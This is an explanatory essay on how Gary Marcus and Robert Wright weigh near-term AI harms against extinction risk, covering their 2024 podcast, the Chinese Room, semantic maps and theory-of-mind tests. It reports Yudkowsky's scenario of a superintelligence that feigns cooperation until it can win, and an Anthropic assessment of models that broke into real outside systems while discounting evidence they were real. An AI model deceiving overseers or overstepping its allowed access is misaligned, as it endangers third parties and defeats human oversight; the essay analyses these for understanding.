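# Gary Marcus and Robert Wright on near-term AI harms and AI doom

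## Who Marcus and Wright are, and what they discussed

Gary Marcus and Robert Wright are American writers who both regard artificial intelligence (AI) as dangerous but disagree about which of its dangers deserves priority. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is among the best-known critics of the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He gives priority to the harm that flawed systems already do or will do within a few years through misinformation, errors that people act on, and deliberate misuse. Wright, a journalist who hosts the Nonzero podcast, worries more about where AI leads in the long run, including the loss of human control, and wants governments to slow it down. They talked for an hour on the podcast in February 2024, but spent more than half of that time on whether AI understands anything. Readers must therefore piece together their disagreement about danger largely from what each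 man has said and written elsewhere.

### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. It runs on a neural network, a web of simple calculating units. Training repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections between these units to improve the predictions. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. Most LLMs use a network design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. For years, their makers improved them mainly by scaling, which means using more data, more computing power and larger networks.

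An LLM can produce fluent but false statements because its basic training rewards predicting text well, not factual accuracy. Researchers call these invented facts hallucinations. They are the most familiar form of unreliability, a model's tendency to give false or erratic output. Misuse is a separate problem, since a system can work as its makers intended and still help someone commit fraud or spread propaganda.

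Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work. Companies and researchers draw these lines in different places, which is one reason they argue about whether AGI is close or already here. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Much of the fear of superintelligence comes from the possibility that alignment fails and people can't stop a more capable system from pursuing some other goal. "Doom" is the informal word for human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI.

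### Gary Marcus

Marcus came to AI through the study of language. In high school he wrote a program that translated Latin into English. According to *Kluge*, Microsoft's notice for a talk he gave there, the experience convinced him that nobody could make a machine understand language without first working out how people understand it. He did his graduate work at MIT under Steven Pinker, who studies language and the mind, and is now a professor emeritus at New York University.

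One of Marcus's early books, *The Algebraic Mind*, deals with a dispute about how thought works. Connectionists model the mind as a neural network that learns from examples. An older tradition models it as a system that applies rules to symbols, much as algebra does. The two differ in how they handle unfamiliar cases. A rule such as "double x" works for any number, including numbers nobody has tried before, whereas a network that has learned doubling from examples may fail on a number very different from those examples. Marcus wanted to bring the two traditions together, as his subtitle, *Integrating Connectionism and Cognitive Science*, suggests. He has argued for much the same thing in AI ever since, and favours neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules, symbols or programs.

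His other books include *The Birth of the Mind*, about genes and thought, and *Kluge*, about the haphazard evolution of the human mind. He had written six books, including *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, by the time of Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), an interview about the state of the field. Marcus criticises machine learning, but he has also studied it and run companies. Singularity Weblog lists two: Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning firm that Uber bought in 2016, and Robust.AI.

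Marcus mainly faults the AI industry for putting too much faith in scaling. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that investors had bet roughly half a trillion dollars on scaling, which he had long doubted, and that scaling alone had failed to produce AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The Decoder reported that he also renewed his call for neurosymbolic systems with explicit world models. A world model here is an internal account of what exists and how it behaves, which a program can consult before it answers.

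The systems have changed since Marcus began making this argument. In August 2026 he was a guest on a podcast episode from The American Prospect (2026) that covered how chatbots had advanced in recent years by combining LLMs with more traditional symbolic systems. To that extent, current products are hybrids of the general kind he had recommended, and his older judgments about pure LLMs do not automatically apply to them. The episode also discussed regulation, drawing on his testimony to Congress.

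### Robert Wright

Wright, who is not an AI researcher, made his name with books about evolution, religion and the direction of history, including *The Moral Animal*, *Nonzero*, *The Evolution of God* and *Why Buddhism Is True*. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* mentions *The God Test*, his 2026 book about AI.

Wright's newsletter and podcast take their name and much of their outlook from his book *Nonzero*. In a zero-sum game, such as poker, one player's winnings are another's losses. In a non-zero-sum game, both sides can gain, as in trade, or both can lose, as in a war that neither wanted. According to Fortune's (2026) summary in an interview with Wright, the book argues that non-zero-sum games have largely shaped human history.

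In 2005 Wright co-founded Bloggingheads.tv, a site that posted video conversations between two people, recorded over the internet. According to Fortune, Ezra Klein, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Megan McArdle made early appearances there, years before video podcasts became common. Marcus appeared there as well. *The Haphazard Mind* (Zimmer, 2008) announced his conversation with the science writer Carl Zimmer about the failings of human minds and Marcus's new book, *Kluge*. Wright did not take part.

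Bloggingheads.tv (2026) still exists and was carrying Wright's Nonzero conversations in November 2026. A large share of them are about foreign policy, but AI has become a regular subject, and Wright has developed much of his thinking about it in public by questioning people who know the field. That November, he called in his newsletter for a national pause on AI.

### The conversation of February 2024

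Wright and Marcus recorded their conversation on 13 February 2024. Wright (2024), in *Does AI Understand Things?*, divides it into nine segments totalling one hour and five seconds. Nonzero's *Does AI Understand Things?* (2024), the version in the podcast feed, gives the public release date as 22 February, and most of its timings are 28 seconds later than those on Wright's page. Wright also published an essay that day giving his own answer, "Yes, AIs 'understand' things". The table lists the segments in the order given on Wright's page, with lengths calculated from the starting times.

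| Start | Length | Segment title |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 1 min 17 s | Gary's background and place in the AI world |
| 1:17 | 7 min 31 s | Are Gary's views on AI paradoxical? |
| 8:48 | 10 min 13 s | Bob: Searle's Chinese Room argument is dead |
| 19:01 | 7 min 5 s | Have LLMs demonstrated "theory of mind"? |
| 26:06 | 5 min 30 s | Arguing the semantics of an LLM's "semantic space" |
| 31:36 | 9 min 16 s | Do LLM representations map onto the real world? |
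| 40:52 | 10 min 51 s | Can (and should) we slow down AI development? |
| 51:43 | 2 min 42 s | Gary: I've never seen a field as myopic as AI today |
| 54:25 | 5 min 40 s | The (symbolic?) future of AI |

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980 to show that a machine could imitate understanding without having any. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. A semantic space is a kind of map inside a model that places words with related meanings close together.

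The four segments on understanding run from 8:48 to 40:52, or 32 minutes, which is 53 per cent of the conversation. Slowing AI down took up just under 11 minutes, or 18 per cent. No segment title mentions misinformation, superintelligence or extinction. These subjects may well have come up, but Wright did not organise the hour around them. Understanding and slowing AI down are loosely connected, since a person who thinks that LLMs already grasp something about the world has a reason to expect more from their successors. But one listener complained in the comments that pointing out what current AI gets wrong does little to answer people who fear a later, much more capable system.

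### What is known of what they said

The audio is public, and the podcast app Metacast advertises a transcript to its users, but far less is openly available in print. *Does AI Understand Things?* (2024), on the blog New Savanna, transcribes one short passage, from about 53:34, in which Marcus complains that a single approach is taking up all the funding and all the graduate students. He told Wright he had "never seen as intellectually narrow a field" and put the share of people working with transformers at "like 95%", plainly a figure of speech. He predicted that by 2030 people would look back and conclude that the field should have tried other things sooner. The passage is about research strategy and does not discuss AI's dangers.

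Wright gave his side in replies to listeners, several of whom thought Marcus had the better of the argument. Wright (2024) asked one critic what he had said to Marcus that was literally incorrect. He also told this critic that he had stressed the semantic map in the conversation and that the criticism ignored it. He told another listener that he had never attributed subjective experience to LLMs and was agnostic about whether they have it.

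The listeners' comments also preserve some of the examples that the two men used. This is second-hand evidence, often from people with a side in the argument, but it is worth more where separate commenters remember the same thing. Two of them recall Marcus describing a self-driving car that ran into an aircraft, apparently because nothing in its training had prepared it for one on its route. More than one remembers his point about negation, which involved asking for a picture of a room with no elephants in it and getting elephants. A single listener lists several further examples:

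- a GPT model that could name Tom Cruise's mother but, in a separate conversation, could not name her son
- invented stories about a pet chicken of Marcus's and a car crash involving Elon Musk
- failures at arithmetic with long numbers

The same listener doubted that these cases proved much, since people also forget things, bluff and make mistakes in mental arithmetic. Another objected that the elephants were the fault of an image generator, and that language models handle negation well.

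According to two commenters, Wright's favourite example was schadenfreude. He had described a situation to a chatbot, apparently one in which somebody is publicly embarrassed, and the chatbot had suggested that onlookers might enjoy it. Wright took this as a sign of understanding, while Marcus, by the commenters' account, attributed it to statistical patterns in the training text.

The comments contain less about the eleven minutes on slowing AI down. One listener, listing what they thought Wright had got wrong, argued that an American tax on AI would only drive research abroad and that a worldwide tax would favour the biggest companies. So a tax seems to have come up as a way to slow development, probably at Wright's suggestion. No comment clearly reports what Marcus thought of it.

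### Whether there were other conversations

A search found only one episode of Nonzero with Marcus as a guest, from 22 February 2024. He appears in no other episode in the available lists, which cover much of the period from 12 November 2022 to November 2026. A second conversation could have taken place during one of the gaps in those lists. The longest gaps run from 20 August 2024 to 9 February 2025, from 22 April to 21 July 2025, and through most of May to October 2026. There are shorter gaps in early 2023, around January 2024, in late spring 2024 and in March 2026.

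Wright also discussed the danger of extinction with other guests on Nonzero. In April 2023 he hosted Roko Mijic and Alexander Campbell for a debate on whether AI threatens humanity's survival. Connor Leahy, who works on AI safety, discussed the same risk that July, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, appeared in November.

Wright has continued to discuss Marcus on Nonzero without him. On 19 August 2025, ten days after Marcus published his verdict on GPT-5, Wright and the psychologist Paul Bloom recorded an episode that included a segment called "Bob deflates the GPT-5 deflation". On 4 September they spent nine minutes on "What Gary Marcus gets right—and (very) wrong—about AI". In *The Case Against AI* (Wright, 2026), recorded on 20 January 2026, Wright returned to the question that had filled most of his hour with Marcus, this time with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two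 sceptics who wrote *The AI Con*.

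## Why Marcus puts present harms first, and how his view has changed

Wright called one of the first segments of the 2024 conversation "Are Gary's views on AI paradoxical?" Marcus thinks that LLMs are overrated and that scaling them won't lead to AGI, but he also thinks they are dangerous enough to need urgent attention from governments. These views can seem to conflict, because a machine that can't do what its makers promise doesn't sound like much of a threat.

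### How AI can be both overrated and dangerous

Eleven months before he spoke to Wright, Marcus explained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* why he saw no conflict. He complained that much of the literature equates the risk of AI with the risk of superintelligence or AGI. People of ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history, and in his view "the critical variable is not intelligence but power". Power often means access, so a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Software gains access when people connect it to the internet, their files or other programs, and Marcus noted that Adept.AI had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool.

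Marcus coined the term "MAI risk", for "mediocre AI", to describe the danger from unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use. An error rate that hardly matters in a laboratory can matter a great deal at that scale. As a hypothetical example, if one chatbot answer in ten thousand did some harm, a service that gave a hundred million answers a day would do harm ten thousand times a day.

People also tend to trust fluent text. In Marchese's *How Do We Ensure an A.I. Future That Allows for Human Thriving?* (2023), a New York Times Magazine interview from that spring, Marcus called this the "gullibility gap". He recalled Eliza, a primitive 1960s program that played a psychotherapist by matching keywords. Some users confided in it anyway. He also mentioned that a chatbot had made up sexual harassment charges against Jonathan Turley, a law professor. Marcus said such inventions would be less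 worrying if everybody treated the systems as a party trick, but that people believe what they read in a search engine from a company they trust.

Criminals don't need a superintelligence to do harm either. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had just warned that LLMs would help fraudsters write convincing messages faster and imitate the style of particular people. Marcus went further, writing that terrorists using LLMs, perhaps combined with mass propaganda, could start a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19, and that many people could die, though perhaps not everyone.

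Marcus was still making this argument in December 2024, when the technology journalist Casey Newton contrasted people who say AI is fake with the mounting evidence that it is real and dangerous. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called this a false dichotomy. He argued that a stupid AI that is blind to facts can still produce propaganda, and that an army might target weapons with a system that hallucinates.

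This resolves most of the paradox. A system can fall short of what its makers promised and still be dangerous, because the danger depends on what happens when people use it. A propagandist may not mind that a model produces falsehoods. But this answer works better for fraud, propaganda and bad advice, which need little more than fluent text, than for breaking into a well-defended computer network, which takes real competence. The more Marcus fears harms that require competence, the more capable he has to admit the systems are. He leaves some room for this, since he told Newton that the tools are "already powerful (though unreliable and untrustworthy)".

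### What he ranks first

Marcus doesn't like ranking risks. When a Google researcher asked him to rank them in March 2023, he replied that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer but that doctors should still work on sepsis. That December, in *AI's 'Fog of War'* (2023), an Atlantic newsletter, he complained about people who argue over short-term and long-term risks "as if one is more important than the other".

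Marcus does put some harms ahead of others, however. In April 2023 the interviewer in Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023) suggested that malicious humans worried him more than malicious machines, and he answered that this was "100% true". His most immediate concern was misinformation in the 2024 American election. He was also alarmed that companies were connecting unreliable systems to everything they could. He thought losing control of self-improving machines was a real possibility, but a later one, and that literal extinction was unlikely. This order reflects how soon he expects each harm and how confident he is that it will come, so it doesn't imply that losing control of a superintelligence would be a smaller disaster than a ruined election.

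### His view in 2023

In late March 2023 Marcus signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, which called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI. His reasons were mostly about the present. He told Marketplace that society had not worked out who was liable for industrial quantities of misinformation, and that the letter would gain a little time. He accepted that others had signed because they feared losing control of machines in the long term. He rated his own concern at nine out of ten, and RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that people worried him more than the technology did. In his April TED talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, Marcus (2023) argued that truth and reason would not survive if untrustworthy systems kept spreading so fast.

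The linguist Emily Bender shared these worries but did not sign the letter. She agreed with some of its policies but dismissed its language about superhuman AI as hype. Marcus was willing to sign alongside people whose scenarios he doubted, so his signature is poor evidence that he feared a takeover. In the New York Times Magazine interview, he said he was not one of the "long-term riskers" who expect robots to take over the planet.

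He did not dismiss long-term risks, though. On 20 May, in The Good Fight's *Will Humanity Survive AI?* (2023), he told the host, political scientist Yascha Mounk, that the industry was on the wrong path to superintelligence but that superior AI might seriously threaten humanity when it eventually came. Two weeks later he told the news agency AFP that he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. According to Taipei Times (2023), he added that people were building systems they couldn't control well, which carried many risks, though perhaps not literally existential ones.

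He defended this position at length later that year on the writer Coleman Hughes's podcast, Conversations with Coleman. The other guests were Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argued that developers don't understand the systems they train and can't choose what goals those systems end up with. He said a machine much smarter than people, and indifferent to them, would probably wipe them out while pursuing something else. Marcus agreed that smarter machines would come, whether in ten years or a thousand, but he didn't see why their goals should lead to human extinction by default. He also thought humans would be hard to eliminate, because some would be in Antarctica and others would survive any given pathogen.

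The most useful part of the exchange was about trial and error. Aaronson favoured work on nearer harms because researchers can observe them, test remedies and perhaps learn something that helps with later systems. Marcus likewise expected humanity to get more than one chance. Hughes compared this to fraud prevention, where a bank that learns from a $10,000 theft may be able to stop a much larger one. Yudkowsky replied that a clever enough system would see no advantage in a small theft. It would cooperate until it could win, so there would be no small failures to learn from. If he is right, practice on present harms is poor preparation for superintelligence. Marcus replied that great intelligence doesn't entail malice or deceit. That doesn't settle whether a system without malice might still hide its aims because hiding them was useful.

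### What changed after 2023

In his reply to Newton, Marcus wrote more about the chance that he was wrong than he had before. He was ready to bet heavily that the returns from scaling LLMs were diminishing, but he "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He wrote that even a 5 per cent chance of error was reason to prepare immediately. He had already called for early work on treaties during the discussion with Yudkowsky, so this was more a change of emphasis than a new belief.

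Marcus's beliefs changed most clearly in the middle of 2025. On 15 May he appeared on the podcast Doom Debates with Liron Shapira. Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* frames their disagreement as whether the probability of doom was about 50 per cent or below 1 per cent. Marcus later recalled that at the time he had thought catastrophe likely but outright doom "vanishingly unlikely". In July, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put his p(doom), or personal estimate of the probability of doom, at "maybe 3%". The only earlier figure he had given was 1 per cent, in a tweet of March 2023. He explained at the time that this was a thought experiment, but added that the true number was not zero.

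Marcus raised his estimate because the behaviour of Elon Musk and his company xAI had shaken him. Progress towards AGI had little to do with it. At the launch of Grok 4 on 9 July, Musk had said that AI would probably be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. Meanwhile, xAI was failing to stop Grok from producing antisemitic and violent text. Marcus imagined a reckless person with worldwide influence, military contracts and a fleet of robots deploying a powerful but badly controlled AI, which would not need to be very smart. He still thought this far from certain, since Grok was a long way from AGI and Musk was very unlikely to get his billion robots within a decade. The higher estimate therefore rests on the same argument about power and access that Marcus had made in 2023, and it did not bring him much closer to Yudkowsky.

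The 3 per cent is also hard to interpret because Marcus gave it no time limit. His post begins with literal extinction and ends with the possibility of "significant harm to the world", a much lower threshold. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that people who quote such figures don't all mean the same thing by doom.

That September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book-length version of Yudkowsky's argument. Marcus gave the advice "Don't panic. Don't dismiss" in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a short post that pointed readers to his review of the book in The Times Literary Supplement. He agreed with the book that rogue AI is possible, that nobody has solved alignment and that superintelligence might come relatively soon. He rejected the claims that a smarter AI would inevitably try to eliminate humanity and that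 people could do nothing to stop it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the review at length in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He answered that the book's argument requires the machine only to be indifferent, not malicious. He added that even a large chance of a superintelligence winning, which Marcus seemed to accept, was reason enough not to build one.

Marcus was only allowing a possibility with the phrase "relatively soon", though it may look like a retreat from his earlier timelines. Days later he signed a call for international limits on AI, but said in *AI red lines* that he couldn't fully endorse the call's use of the word "soon". His view of LLMs as practice for something more dangerous hasn't changed much either. In December 2025, at an event covered in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he called them a "dress rehearsal"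 for AGI and said that nobody can really align them. He had used the same phrase in March 2023.

However, his tone towards people who talk about doom has hardened. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how millions of people then discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss odds of catastrophe of 10 or 20 per cent. Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued his account of what people inside the laboratories think. But he told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, and wrote that the constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. In March 2023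 he had written that criticising people for worrying about the wrong risks helped nobody. He seems to have changed his mind about the effects of doom talk, but he has long doubted that extinction is near.

Marcus is no less worried about AI in general than he was before. In 2023 he talked mainly about elections and truth. In October 2026 he predicted that AI would cost lives and said that letting companies police themselves leaves infrastructure vulnerable, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026).

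### Likelihood and expected loss

Someone might accept most of Marcus's judgments and still put the risk of catastrophe ahead of present harms. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that AI keeps progressing rapidly and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that it kills everyone. The combined probability is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 40 million expected deaths. In this example either everyone dies or nobody does, so the figure is an average over possible outcomes.

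A nearer harm with a 90 per cent chance of killing 100,000 people would have 90,000 expected deaths. It ranks first by likelihood, at 90 per cent against 0.5 per cent for the remote catastrophe, but the catastrophe ranks first by expected loss, which is more than 400 times as large. Marcus's own 3 per cent, if he meant extinction, would imply 240 million expected deaths.

Marcus could reply that these probabilities are made up. Asked in 2023 how likely such disasters are, he said, "We have no earthly idea." Axios likewise reports that no scientific method can settle the odds. If the probability is one in ten thousand instead of 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to 40,000 and the nearer harm comes first again.

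He has also objected to the way people reach high estimates. In his review he accused Yudkowsky and Soares of telling stories in which one improbable thing follows another. Five steps that each have a 50 per cent chance will all happen only about 3 per cent of the time. Mowshowitz replied that a superintelligence would try many routes and keep others in reserve. Ten independent routes with a 3 per cent chance each would give it roughly a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real routes would not be independent, so this figure is no more reliable than the first, but it shows how much the estimate depends on whether success is assumed to require every step in a chain or just one of several routes.

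The true probability could be higher than the guess as well as lower, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify putting present harms first. Marcus reasoned that way himself when he told Newton that a 5 per cent chance of error was enough to require preparation. A better defence of his priorities compares how much good the same work could do on each problem. In the example, a year of work that halved the nearer harm would save 45,000 expected lives, while the same work would save 40,000 if it cut the remote risk by only a thousandth of its size. Aaronson makes this kind of argument for starting with problems that give feedback, but it fails if Yudkowsky is right that the lessons don't carry over.

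### How the ranking holds up in 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 support Marcus's claim that present systems already cause trouble, though not always in the way he predicted. On 8 October OpenAI said that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators got nearly 100 articles published or republished under false names, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little notice. Marcus expected this kind of misuse without superintelligence, but the campaigns fell far short of the "information apocalypse" feared in 2023, and both relied on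 older methods as well as on AI.

Ordinary chatbot errors may deserve a higher place than Marcus gave them in 2023. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported a test of seven chatbots before the November midterm elections. In October, 14 per cent of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, including one in three of those from Anthropic's Claude and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the non-profit behind the test said that the web version gave comparable results. Nobody has shown how many people missed a vote because of such answers. Still, a wrong polling date does damage only if a voter believes it, whereas Marcus feared in 2023 that by the next election nobody would believe anything.

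A third case is harder to place in his order. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. This was partly unreliability, since the models misjudged where they were and people had given them more access than intended. But Anthropic also judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pressed on recklessly with their tasks. It found no attempt at concealment, so the incidents don't support Yudkowsky's picture of a machine that waits for its moment. But the break-ins took considerable hacking skill, so they fit "mediocre AI" less well than a misleading answer about an election does.

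## Whether language models understand, and what that implies for risk

The skill that Anthropic's models showed in those break-ins is relevant to whether LLMs understand the world, the question that took up most of the 2024 conversation. If LLMs only reproduce patterns in what people have written, their abilities may fail in unfamiliar situations, whereas some understanding of the world would help them cope. Wright opened by claiming that the best-known argument against machine understanding is dead.

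### The Chinese Room

In 1980 John Searle imagined himself locked in a room. Someone passes in slips of paper covered with Chinese characters, which he can't read. He doesn't even know that they are questions. But he has a set of written rules for which shapes to send back in response to which, and the rules are so good that Chinese speakers outside take him for one of them. The argument then goes:

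1. A computer program, like Searle's rules, turns some symbols into others by their shapes alone.
2. Searle can follow the rules perfectly and still understand no Chinese.
3. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that Searle lacks.
4. So running a program is not enough to give a computer understanding.

Searle argued that programs have syntax, or rules for handling symbols, but no semantics, or meaning. Wright disputes this premise in *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, the Nonzero essay he published with the episode. He accepts that the premise may have been true of AI in 1980, but argues that LLMs do connect words to meaning and use this connection to get from a question to an answer.

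### Semantic space

The connection Wright has in mind is the semantic map. During training, a model learns to represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers that gives the word's position in a space. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for how much a thing resembles a pet and one for how closely it is linked to naval warfare. Dog might be (0.9, 0.1), cat (0.8, 0.2) and aircraft carrier (0.1, 0.9).

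A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths:

- dog and cat: (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (√0.82 × √0.68) ≈ 0.99
- dog and aircraft carrier: (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (√0.82 × √0.82) ≈ 0.22

Real models use thousands of numbers for each word, and few of those numbers have a meaning as simple as "resembles a pet". Directions in the space can also have meaning. In a famous example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

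Wright thinks a tiger's position in such a space does much the same job as whatever in a person's brain records that tigers are fast, striped and deadly. He anticipates the objection that the space only relates words to other words, and replies that newer models also process images. Such a model can identify an apple through a phone's camera and then suggest desserts. His claim is narrower than his title suggests. In the comments under the essay, he said that representing meaning is one "element of understanding", and in the essay he grants that LLMs lack others.

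There is also evidence that representations inside a model affect what it does. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Understanding AI "Understanding" with Robert Wright*, Wright and the podcaster Nathan Labenz discuss an experiment in which Anthropic found the internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and strengthened it. When users asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Engineers could therefore find and adjust the concept inside the model, so it was not just a label that observers had put on the output.

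Wright emphasizes that nobody chose the numbers by hand. In his 2026 book, he writes that the machines "discovered" that words have meanings. Finite Ape's *The God Test*, a review of the book, objects that researchers had been working on vectors for meaning since the 1950s and designed their models to learn them. This is a fair complaint about Wright's history, and it makes the maps less surprising. But it doesn't show that the maps fail at what the researchers built them to do, which is to capture meaning.

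Eric Holloway replied to Wright more directly in Mind Matters' *Tech Hype Watch* (2024), published by a centre that champions human exceptionalism. Holloway pointed out that the man in the room could do the vector arithmetic by hand, using a far more complicated rulebook, and still know no Chinese. That is true, but Wright looks for understanding in the structures that lead from the question to the answer. He doesn't expect to find it in the man, just as nobody expects a single brain cell to understand Chinese. Holloway also argued that everything physical reduces to computation, so Searle's argument applies to any future machine. If so, it also applies to human brains, unless the mind is more than physical.

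Wright has a good case that some programs contain a working form of what Searle said no program could have. But he hasn't refuted the view that real meaning requires more than the right kind of information processing.

### Understanding and experience

Many of them think understanding requires consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle himself said in 2010 that his conclusion was about consciousness as well as meaning. Wright notes that Searle's original paper doesn't mention consciousness. Wright uses "understanding" to mean processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people understand something, and he treats whether it feels like anything to be an LLM as a separate question.

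A listener on Nonzero objected that understanding requires awareness. Wright replied that the listener could define the word that way, but that this left nothing to debate, since nobody can check a machine for awareness. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026), a philosophical paper, likewise argues that a system can grasp meaning without experiencing it. Wright put the chance that consciousness could exist outside living tissue at about 50 per cent, though he found it hard to imagine that LLMs were sentient. Marcus calls the idea that current LLMs might have some consciousness "absolutely ludicrous". Even if he and Wright agreed about consciousness, they could still disagree about whether a model has a usable picture of the world.

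### Why Marcus says a map of words is not a model of the world

Marcus's doubts come from his own experiments. He describes one from 1998 in *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, a World Science Festival interview with the physicist Brian Greene. He trained neural networks to return whatever binary number he gave them, but every number in the training set ended in the same digit. The networks could then copy most new numbers with that ending, but failed on numbers ending in the other digit. A person would probably have seen that the rule was to copy. Marcus compares the training examples to a cloud of points. Networks do well inside the cloud and badly far outside it, and he thinks this is still true of LLMs, which in his view build "an approximation of how people use words".

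Marcus makes this point with his example of the Tesla that hit a jet. A driver who has never met an aircraft on the road still knows not to run into one, because it is large, solid and in the way. A map that places "jet" near "wing" and "airport" isn't enough to track a particular jet straight ahead. The system needs a world model that it can update as things happen. The crash illustrates Marcus's general worry about learning from examples, but it is weak evidence about chatbots, since an LLM was not driving the car.

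Wright's schadenfreude example suggests that the chatbot does understand. But a single success can't show whether it applied a concept to a new case or matched a familiar pattern, because nobody knows how similar the closest scene in its training text was. A better test would use many new stories, then change small details that reverse the right answer.

### Theory-of-mind tests

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, ran a test of this kind on 11 models, using 40 new stories about false beliefs. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label but doesn't look inside. The model has to predict both what is in the bag and what Sam will tell a friend she has found.

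Each story also had three versions in which Sam's belief was true, for instance because she had looked inside. Kosinski swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four versions, which made eight scenarios with two questions each. A model had to answer all 16 questions correctly to pass a task. GPT-4 passed 75 per cent of the 40 tasks, about the same as six-year-olds in earlier studies, while GPT-3.5 passed 20 per cent. The comparison with children is rough, because researchers don't usually score children so strictly. Weaker models did much worse once Kosinski added the extra versions. One version of GPT-3 fell from 60 to 20 per cent, which suggests that it had often answered as though the person in the story must be wrong.

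Kosinski had published his first results without these controls, and Ullman showed why they mattered in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 per cent probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. When he added that Sam couldn't read, the figure was 98 per cent. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average, since a machine that gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails at 213 × 261 probably hasn't learned to multiply.

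Kosinski answered that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 stories, and that the model might have been confused about transparency rather than about minds. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) later gave some support to this second point. Models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. This partly defends the models' theory of mind, but it doesn't help Wright much against Marcus, because knowing how containers work is part of having a model of the world.

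De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested newer LLMs called reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer, on new tasks based on Ullman's changes. These models coped better with altered stories than earlier ones had, but the researchers think they had become more consistent at finding the right answer and had not acquired a new kind of social reasoning.

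*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent with one another. The model came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do were often inconsistent with its inferences about their mental states. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result may not hold for the best systems of late 2026, but it does show that a model can score well on a test without having the coherent picture the test is meant to detect.

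### Does shallow understanding make AI safer?

One of Wright's listeners concluded that, because LLMs don't understand anything, they are "far less of a threat" than Wright thinks. The listener thought the main danger was people relying on them, citing Air Canada, which had to honour a discount its chatbot had made up. Marcus rightly doesn't draw the same conclusion, which conflates understanding, capability and reliability. Capability is what a system can do at its best, and reliability is how consistently it does it. Understanding, in Wright's sense, affects risk mainly by affecting capability and reliability.

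| Risk | Capability needed | Reliability needed | Understanding needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and fraud | Fluent, convincing text | Little, because people can discard bad output | Little |
| Bad advice | Text that people trust | None, since errors cause the harm | None, and a lack of it makes errors more likely |
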